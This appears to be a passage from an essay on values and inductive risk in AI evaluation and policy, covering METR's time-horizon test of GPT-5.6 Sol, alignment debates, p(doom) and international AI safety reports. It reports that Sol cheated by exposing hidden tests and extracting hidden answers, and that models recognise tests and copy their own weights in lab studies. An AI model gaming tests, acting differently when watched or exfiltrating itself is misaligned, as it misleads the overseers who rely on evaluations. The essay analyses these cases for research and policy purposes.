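The researchers had to decide what would count as success before they could estimate any effect. People with AI models did better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Requiring all three core tasks makes sense if a failure at any stage would stop an attacker. Progress through the steps matters more to someone worried about an attacker who has longer than eight weeks, because a person who gets further in that time may eventually finish.

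The result for one task, cell culture, also depended on whether the researchers included 25 people who missed too many sessions. When they included everyone, 69 per cent of those with AI models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. If the models made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When they left out the 25, the rates were 80 and 62.5 per cent, and the probability fell to 0.025. A reader who saw only the second analysis would think that the models had made a statistically significant improvement.

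Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, distinguish choices like these from claims of fact. The claim that four people completed the core tasks is true or false, but the decision to make the core tasks the main outcome can only be adequate or inadequate for some purpose, and people's purposes reflect their values. Harvard and Winsberg call the danger of choosing badly "representational risk". They reserve "inductive risk" for the danger of endorsing a false claim, which is narrower than Douglas's use of the term. They also think values cannot be confined to an indirect role when scientists decide what to represent.

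They are right that no further evidence could reveal the correct outcome for a trial, but that doesn't mean the researchers' values must determine what readers learn. Hong and colleagues published results for the core tasks, each task and the individual steps, with and without the people who missed sessions, so a reader who disagrees with their main outcome can use another. But readers cannot learn from the trial how much AI models help trained biologists, because the researchers didn't measure that.

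### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to make a similar choice in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, a horizon of 11 hours does not mean the model can run for 11 hours.

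Sol often cheated. In some runs it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would check its work, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

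| Runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and it cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers discard those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would therefore be below 20 hours under the first rule, 20 hours under the second and above 20 hours under the third.

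The right rule depends on what the number is for. A company that wants software written to its specifications should count cheating as failure, because a program that only passes the tests is useless to it. METR uses this rule as its standard, and applying it to every model makes the models' scores easier to compare. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol's 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

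Someone who worries about what a model could do against its developer's wishes has a reason to count cheating as success, since finding a flaw in a testing system takes skill. But copying a hidden answer to a long task does not show that the model could have done the work, so the 270-hour figure is a poor measure of whether Sol could carry out a long research project. For anyone who wants to know whether the model is trustworthy, how much it cheated matters more than any of the three horizons.

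A third reader might want to know how well Sol would have done if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the cheating runs answers this only if the model would have solved the same share of those tasks as of the others. That is doubtful, because a model may cheat mostly when it cannot find an honest solution. In the invented example, the honest success rate could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if the model would have failed all four tasks, to 70 per cent, if it would have solved them all. The other two rules thus give lower and upper limits, but for Sol these are too far apart to be much use. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

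METR deserves credit for publishing all three estimates and saying that none was a robust measurement. Given only the 11.3-hour estimate, readers could reasonably have thought that Sol was no advance on older models, and given only the highest, they might have feared that it could already replace researchers. METR could also narrow the gap between the estimates by repairing the flaws in its tasks and running them again. It believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

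METR still judged the danger, concluding that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so a reader cannot reproduce them by picking a row of the table. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

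### Error costs in machine learning

METR chose how to score a finished model. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) argues that social values can also affect how people build one. He discusses binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without cancer. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier to reduce the total loss from its mistakes on past cases. With the same data, the algorithm will produce a different classifier if a missed cancer counts as a much larger loss than a false alarm. Karaca argues that the data do not determine these losses, so the builders need social values to set them.

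Treating all mistakes as equal does not avoid the problem. If one patient in 100 has cancer, a classifier that labels every patient healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but finds no cancers.

In Karaca's main example, a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The model's builders have to weigh the loss from refusing a good customer against the loss from lending to a bad one. He thinks they should do this according to the bank's "inductive risk profile", meaning how much risk it can bear.

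One objection to this account is that the bank could supply the losses itself, so the builders would need no values of their own. They could also build a probabilistic classifier, which Karaca mentions only in a footnote. It would estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank would choose the threshold. A cautious bank that requires a 90 per cent chance and a bolder one that requires 67 per cent could then use the same classifier, just as Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could use the same probability for the vaccine.

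The objection refutes the claim that builders must always choose the losses, but it is weaker when the probabilities are unreliable. A simple classifier might be accurate for most applicants but not for those near the cautious bank's threshold, and improving it there might make it worse elsewhere. The builders then have to know which applicants matter most to the user. The objection also leaves out the applicants, who do not get to supply any losses. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan counts its own lost profit but not the harm to a family that could not buy a home.

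Karaca partly agrees with Jeffrey, because he thinks measuring how well a classifier fits its test data involves no social values. He also thinks the reasons for choosing a measure are purely epistemic. This is doubtful for one measure he recommends, the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose one classifier finds 90 per cent of cancers, but only half its alarms are correct. Another finds half the cancers, and 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. Both have an F1 score of 0.64, although a doctor who fears missing a cancer would much prefer the first. If the builders publish both shares instead of the combined score, the doctor can decide which classifier to use.

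### What readers can decide for themselves

Publishing both shares is an example of conditional reporting, in which researchers state what follows from each option. This removes a value judgment from their report when the options are few, the researchers can work out the result of each, and readers know which one suits their purpose. The scoring rule for Sol meets these conditions fairly well. METR did not have to decide whether obedience or raw ability mattered more, because it could give a figure for each.

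Conditional reporting can also show that a choice hardly matters. Harvard and Winsberg argue that reporting a probability does not free scientists from values, because they still have to choose how to represent their uncertainty. Hong and colleagues made such a choice when they selected one of four Bayesian models. But the other three gave broadly similar estimates of the overall effect, so the choice makes little difference to a reader interested in that effect.

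In other cases, someone else has to make the judgment instead. A newspaper with room for one figure has to choose between 11.3 and 270 hours, and a company could quote the low figure to a regulator and the high one to investors. Researchers can make such selective quoting harder by naming a standard rule before they see the results and publishing the alternatives beside it. They would still be choosing which figure most people remember, so they should say what purpose the standard rule serves.

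Researchers have to make some judgments themselves because there are too many to report separately. Before METR could apply any of its three rules, it had to decide which runs involved cheating. Under the standard rule, flagging a clever but legitimate shortcut makes the model look less capable, and overlooking an exploit makes it look more capable. METR could publish separate horizons for strict and loose definitions of cheating, but its testers would still have to judge the doubtful runs one by one, much as the pathologists had to judge the rat livers.

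## The claim that AI alignment is hard

When GPT-5.6 Sol copied hidden answers during METR's tests, it was probably not doing what OpenAI wanted. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and the task of preventing this is called alignment. Many of them say that alignment is hard, which can mean at least three things:

- Current methods of aligning AI often fail.
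- Such methods will also fail for much more capable systems.
- A failure in one of those systems would be catastrophic and hard to reverse.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and people can accept one without accepting the others.

### Present failures and future ones

Researchers can test directly whether current methods fail, and Sol's frequent cheating is one sign that they do. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

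Pessimists can cite OpenAI's decision as evidence that a leading developer could not make its newest model respect limits, and optimists can cite it as evidence that tests revealed this before the public got the model. Both are right, but tests reveal only the failures that occur during them, so the decision is weak evidence about a future model that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

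Nobody can yet test alignment methods on much more capable systems. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only current technology. The same caution applies to pessimists who extrapolate from a model that cheats on programming tests to one that seizes power.

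Whether a failure would be catastrophic depends on the system itself, what people let it control, whether they can switch it off, and how quickly they can repair the damage.

### Two views of advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accept all three claims. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They argue that developers grow such systems through training and cannot choose exactly which goals result, and that humanity would not get a second attempt.

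An article in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters because developers might learn enough from weaker systems' failures to prevent worse failures later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept much of the claim that current methods fail. They call attempts to train models to refuse misuse "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix this, because a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They also grant that leading models have shown some deception. But they consider deception an engineering problem,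 and they expect the main protection to come from outside the model, through spam filters, secure infrastructure and human control of important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies will not give important work to a system that has failed at minor work. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. This is a good argument about systems that fail openly, but it does not cover a system that behaves well in minor jobs in order to get a major one. For that case, they rely on developers' ability to detect deception by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether detection will keep up with deception. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, denies that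 control without alignment is enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The astronomers had good reason to keep measuring, so the example does not support giving speculative risks a low priority.

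### One failure in 10,000 tasks

Suppose two experts agree that an AI system fails seriously once in every 10,000 tasks, for example by deleting a customer's records. A company gives it 10,000 tasks a day, so it fails about once a day. One expert calls this manageable because the company keeps backups. The other says alignment remains unsolved as long as the system harms a customer every day.

More tests would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the failure rate. If each task saves the company $20, the system saves $200,000 a day. That leaves a large net gain if a failure costs $50,000, but a large net loss if it costs $500,000. Even if the experts agreed about the costs, they might disagree about whether savings for the company can justify losses for its customers. "Solved" is therefore partly evaluative, like "safe".

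*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. They point out that even a minimal hazard can produce a high risk when exposure is high. If the company increased its use of the model to a million tasks a day, it would have 100 failures a day, and staff who could repair one might be unable to repair 100. The expert who called the problem manageable could then be wrong even though the model had not changed.

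Suppose also that one serious failure in 1,000 is irreversible. At 10,000 tasks a day, the company has about a 31 per cent chance of at least one irreversible failure within a year. An expert could reasonably call the reversible failures manageable and the irreversible ones unsolved. The two experts would argue less about the word "hard" if each stated the failure rate, the amount of use and the harm she had in mind.

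The discussion so far has assumed that the experts know the failure rate. In practice they have to infer it from tests, and that inference involves inductive risk. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a system would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure. A developer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower needs about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. Showing with the same confidence that irreversible failures are rarer than one in 10 million would take about 30 million tasks without an irreversible failure. The developer has to decide how much confidence is enough. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

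### Who must produce the evidence

When nobody can run enough tests, the decision to release an AI system may depend on who has the burden of proof. If critics must show that the system is dangerous, the developer can keep it on the market until they do. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, who must show that the system is safe before releasing it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" and falls on people who want restrictions. This is a reasonable principle about coercion, and it resembles Ward and Creel's argument for hedging. But people whom a system might harm can also reasonably reject the developer's belief that it is safe, and they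 did not agree to the risk. The principle protects the developer only if being restricted is a more serious imposition than being put at risk, which is a value judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that people who distrust all the forecasts cannot be so confident about this one. The reader is right, because a rule about who must justify coercion is not evidence about what coercion would do. Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason, that keeping powerful AI in few hands concentrates the market and makes society less resilient, but this too needs evidence.

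Experts also have to decide how far to trust a trend. Suppose three successive generations of models fail seriously once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. One expert expects the next generation to fail once in 100,000. Another thinks the next model may be the first that can tell when someone is testing it, so the old figures are weak evidence of how it will behave. Neither can check until the model exists. A developer can rely on the trend for a program that sorts mail and watch for mistakes, but it should want much more evidence for a system that could disable its own monitoring, because the developer may be unable to correct a mistake.

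### Giving a probability of catastrophe

Jeffrey would advise reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do. AI researchers often do this with "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). These people may not all be estimating the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability.

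People who give the same p(doom) can also disagree about how hard alignment is. Suppose one expert thinks alignment methods have an 80 per cent chance of failing for advanced systems, and that such a failure has a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Another puts these chances at 10 per cent and 80 per cent. Both report a p(doom) of 8 per cent, but only the first thinks the methods will probably fail.

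Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable for public policy. A forecaster can justify a probability from comparable past cases, as insurers do, or from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. For extinction caused by AI, neither exists, so they think forecasters can only guess. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records on other questions.

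The difference matters for policy. An official who thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction should restrict AI if the probability of extinction is above 1 per cent. She should therefore restrict it if she trusts the AI experts' median, but not if she trusts the forecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on the forecasters, if on anyone, but they doubt that a good record on elections shows skill at predicting extinction. They also calculate that track records can hardly reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first always reports it, while the second never reports less than 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

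This is a strong case against treating any of the figures as a measurement, but officials still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. An official who rejects restrictions because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the danger were below her threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of estimates, including when the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their confidence added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Making society more resilient may meet both conditions, though *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay for the Knight Institute, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

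Another reader asked whether p(doom) accounts for the precautions people will take. If an expert puts it at 1 per cent because she expects strict regulation, an official who cites her figure to show that regulation is unnecessary misuses it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you have not seen, the evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. It rules out a star on only two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. Someone who judges only by the sides she has seen would give a probability of one in three.

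In the same way, an expert who gives a 25 per cent probability of extinction may have strong evidence that extinction is unlikely, with both Belief and Plausibility at 25 per cent. Or she may have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent. Two figures are more informative than one, but an official must still choose which to act on. An official who wants proof of danger will use the Belief, while one who wants proof of safety will use the Plausibility. Lohn's method therefore shows how much the decision depends on the burden of proof, but does not determine who should bear it.

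### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 10 per cent of those invited took part. Two thirds were academics, and only 9 per cent, or about ten people, were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The table gives the respondents' average agreement with three statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

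| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion, with people in one seeing AI as a controllable tool and people in the other expecting uncontrollable agents that try to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about safety research. Only 21 per cent of all respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought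 we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Reading a short article during the survey barely changed respondents' opinions. One article is a weak test, but Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments well and still reject them.

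Overall, 43 per cent of respondents thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a disaster is less likely than others claim and still consider it bad enough to work on preventing.

### Definitions of general AI

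Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine enters an average American home and makes coffee. A system could meet one of these standards and fail the others, so experts who use different definitions may disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they agree about what any particular machine can do.

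In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every such definition reflects a view about which abilities are valuable. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. OpenAI's definition, for example, gives no weight to work that nobody pays for. Their argument concerns the meaning of the term, but applying the term also involves inductive risk, as applying capability thresholds does. If a law required extra safeguards for AGI, a company would have to decide how many kinds of work to test before announcing that it had built such a system.

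Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the common assumption that intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. They suggest it could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. On that definition, a machine that turned everything into paperclips would not be fully intelligent, and a fully intelligent machine might seem less likely to be misaligned. But the paperclip machine would be just as dangerous under either definition.

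### Wishful and fearful thinking

People who disagree about alignment often accuse each other of believing what they want or fear. In Douglas's terms, they accuse each other of letting values play a direct role, as when an expert treats a system's benefits as evidence that it will work, or the deaths a failure would cause as evidence that it will fail. One way to check is to ask the expert what failure rate she would predict if the same system did the same task with nothing at stake. If her prediction changes, her values are probably affecting her estimate as well as her evidence threshold.

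*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accuses optimists of wishful thinking. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people, including the paper's own author, would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is no objection to its arguments. Field's survey offers slightly better evidence of wishful thinking. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). Some of them may have believed what suited their preferences. But someone who thinks the off switch will work also has a good reason to be less afraid of building AGI, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

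Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that pessimists' estimates are biased upward, because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community and because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither is enough to establish how large the bias is. Selection could also bias estimates downward, if people who think AI will be disastrous refuse to join the companies that build it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That burden may justify making pessimists argue first, but it isn't evidence that their estimates are too high. To judge that, we would have to look for downward biases as well as upward ones.

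Some pessimists reach their conclusion without distorting any estimate. They regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. If extinction is a billion times as bad as a needless ban, a ban is justified when the probability of extinction is above about one in a billion. Douglas's rule would allow this threshold, but someone who used it would still support the ban if new research cut her estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to one in a million.

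## The International AI Safety Report: how to state risk judgments

Governments that hear such different things from experts have asked for a shared account of the evidence, as they did for climate change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what general-purpose AI systems can do, what dangers they pose and how well existing precautions work. Most ministers will never read the underlying studies, so they depend on how the writers word their judgments.

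### Who wrote the report

The governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the series, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads a team of more than 30 writers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who reviewed a draft, as did senior academics, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept.

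Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, IISD says their report "recommends layering multiple approaches". They wrote only that several layers of safeguards make risk management more robust. Hempel called this kind of claim an instrumental judgment, and anyone who already wants robust risk management will naturally take it as advice.

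When experts disagree, the writers usually say so and explain why. For example, some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible and others do not, which the writers attribute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. The contributors are divided too. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, but another senior adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, has put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's view. This lets a divided group publish together, but readers cannot tell how many people "some experts" refers to, or whether any contributor objected to a particular sentence.

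### Three risk statements

Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They illustrate this with four scenarios from the OECD. In the slowest, AI systems still need detailed instructions and people to check their work. In the fastest, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

The evidence is mostly about trends. According to one cited study, AI systems can complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes about 80 per cent of the time, and the length of the tasks they can complete this reliably has doubled every seven months. If that rate continued from the end of 2025, the length would reach about 58 hours, or seven working days, by the start of 2030. It would be just over five hours if the doubling time were 14 months and about 2,000 hours, or a working year, if it were four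 months, so a wide range of estimates is reasonable.

But the report gives none of the four scenarios a probability and does not specify how probable an outcome must be to count as plausible. Since the scenarios cover almost everything except AI getting worse, the statement can hardly be false. Later, the report gives something more useful, forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among generalists with strong records. The word "plausible" in the executive summary covers both figures, but an official with a threshold of 10 per cent should prepare for this outcome if she trusts the specialists and not if she trusts the generalists.

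Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Strictly, this is a well-documented claim about what the companies did, and it would be true even if the models were no help at all. The evidence about the danger is mixed. One model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and one study found that AI gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, but earlier studies had found little or no effect. Researchers can seldom test the danger directly, because such tests might break laws or treaties.

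The writers again give no probability, and they repeat the companies' phrase without stating the companies' evidential threshold. In the introduction, they say that developers could not "confidently" rule out the danger, but they don't say how confident the developers needed to be. The confidence required depends partly on values, so independent experts who repeat such a verdict are passing on someone else's value judgment.

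The writers are much firmer about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They state that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks, and they have good evidence for this. An AI system would need several abilities at once, and the systems they describe failed at more than one of them. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves. The main evidence on the other side comes from laboratories. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server.

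However, Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise tests, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. This weakens any denial that rests on test results, just as WHO's denial of airborne spread was weakened by its reliance on investigators who might have missed it. The report does not say how sure its writers needed to be before denying the danger, or why they could deny this one outright when the companies could not rule out the other. The denial also relies on evidence published before December 2025, when the best systems completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours. By June 2026, METR's standard estimate of that task length for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, though METR did not consider the estimate robust. The denial may still have been correct, but a minister who read it that summer could not tell which new results should make her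 doubt it.

### Words without a scale

Bengio and colleagues do not include a scale like the IPCC's, which ties words to probabilities, when they explain their methods. In a table on cyberattacks, they judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, giving reasons for each judgment but no figure. An IPCC author would use "very likely" to mean at least 90 per cent and "likely" to mean at least 66 per cent, but readers cannot assume that Bengio and colleagues meant the same. The terms also don't indicate how much AI contributed, and it could have helped with just one attack in a hundred.

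One reason to avoid numbers is that a scale would tempt writers to give the kind of extinction probability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork. But this applies much less to phishing, which is common and which investigators can count. The IPCC's confidence scale requires no probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues already discuss how good the evidence is under the heading "Evidence gaps" in their sections on individual risks. If they ended each discussion with a confidence level, readers could compare the evidence on loss of control with the evidence on phishing.

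### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Here a whole government faces inductive risk. The writers describe both errors without saying which is worse, and to that extent the description is neutral. But it leaves out policies between acting and waiting. An invented example shows how much these can matter. Suppose a danger is 20 per cent likely to be real, and a study will settle the question in a year. If the danger is real, each year without a safeguard does 10 units of harm. The safeguard prevents all of this harm but costs 1 unit a year. The government considers the next ten years.

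| Policy | Total if the danger is real | Total if it is not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the study, then act if necessary | 19 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Act now, and lift the safeguard if the study shows it is needless | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Act now with a safeguard that nobody can lift | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Acting now is the best policy if the government can remove the safeguard later and the worst if it cannot. If a year without the safeguard would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, the expected total for waiting rises to 21.8, which is worse than even the permanent safeguard. Much of the dilemma therefore depends on whether people can undo the rule or the harm. These are largely factual questions that experts can investigate without deciding which error is worse.

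The word "dilemma" also suits some risks better than others. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence of harm from AI-generated media is already robust. If a report presented every AI risk as a dilemma, a government could wrongly blame a lack of evidence for its delay in acting on fake intimate images.

The wording can also favour one side. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel described the problem by saying that once the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". This description mentions only the error of waiting. Someone reading it would probably conclude that governments should act now, although the panel had not compared the two errors.

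### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, and the panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so ministers should not treat agreement between the panel and the Safety Report as two fully independent opinions.

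According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The warning about agents is informative because the panel adds that some already disobey. Bengio's statement, like the statement that science cannot guarantee a new vaccine will never harm anyone, does not indicate how likely the harm is. It would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was 50 per cent or one in a billion.

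The panel's rule for including findings may encourage such wording. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the rule required a broad scientific consensus. Suppose that 25 of the 40 members think a catastrophe is at least 5 per cent likely and 15 think it is less likely. They have no consensus on the figure, but all 40 can agree that nobody can guarantee safety. A minister who reads only that agreed sentence won't learn the figure or that the members disagree about it. The panel could publish both without lowering its standard, because all 40 agree that they are divided.

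The panel also warned that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. In February, Bengio and colleagues had projected that agents would complete several-day tasks by 2030, and only if the trend continued. New evidence may justify the stronger claim, but neither group gave a probability, so readers cannot tell whether the evidence had changed or one group was more willing to make a forecast.

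At the launch, speakers turned the panel's findings into advice. Ressa said the risks were "too high", which presupposes some acceptable level, and UN News (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres telling governments "do not wait". Guterres is a political official and is entitled to give such advice. But a government that weighs the errors differently could accept all of the panel's evidence and still decide to wait.

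### Four ways to report a risk

Suppose evaluators have tested Model X and think there is a 3 per cent chance that it would give beginners serious help towards a biological weapon. They could report this to the government in at least four ways.

They could report only the evidence, including the 3 per cent, as Jeffrey would advise. This works well for research papers and for regulators with their own experts, because each reader can apply her own threshold. But a minister who has never considered what her threshold is will probably accept the first verdict she is offered, which may be the developer's.

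The evaluators could instead give a verdict and disclose the values behind it. They might advise release because the probability of danger is below 5 per cent, the threshold that follows from considering a missed danger 19 times as bad as a needless delay. This suits an emergency, when nobody has time to consult the public. A minister who weighs the errors differently can see that the verdict rests on values she doesn't share, but she needs the probability to reach her own. Disclosure can mislead. If the probability is 3 per cent, any ratio below about 32 to 1 leads to release, so evaluators who had already decided to approve the model could pick whichever of these ratios sounded most responsible. They should therefore state the ratio before they see the results.

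A public body could set the threshold, so that the evaluators only have to judge whether Model X meets it. This is the best arrangement for decisions that come up repeatedly, because developers know the standard in advance and voters can remove the politicians who chose it. It fails when the body has set no standard or when the people affected don't accept its authority. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke argues that bodies working between science and politics need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and decline when they lose the balance between them. A threshold set by the UN would face this difficulty, because the United States, which has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, voted against the UN's AI panel.

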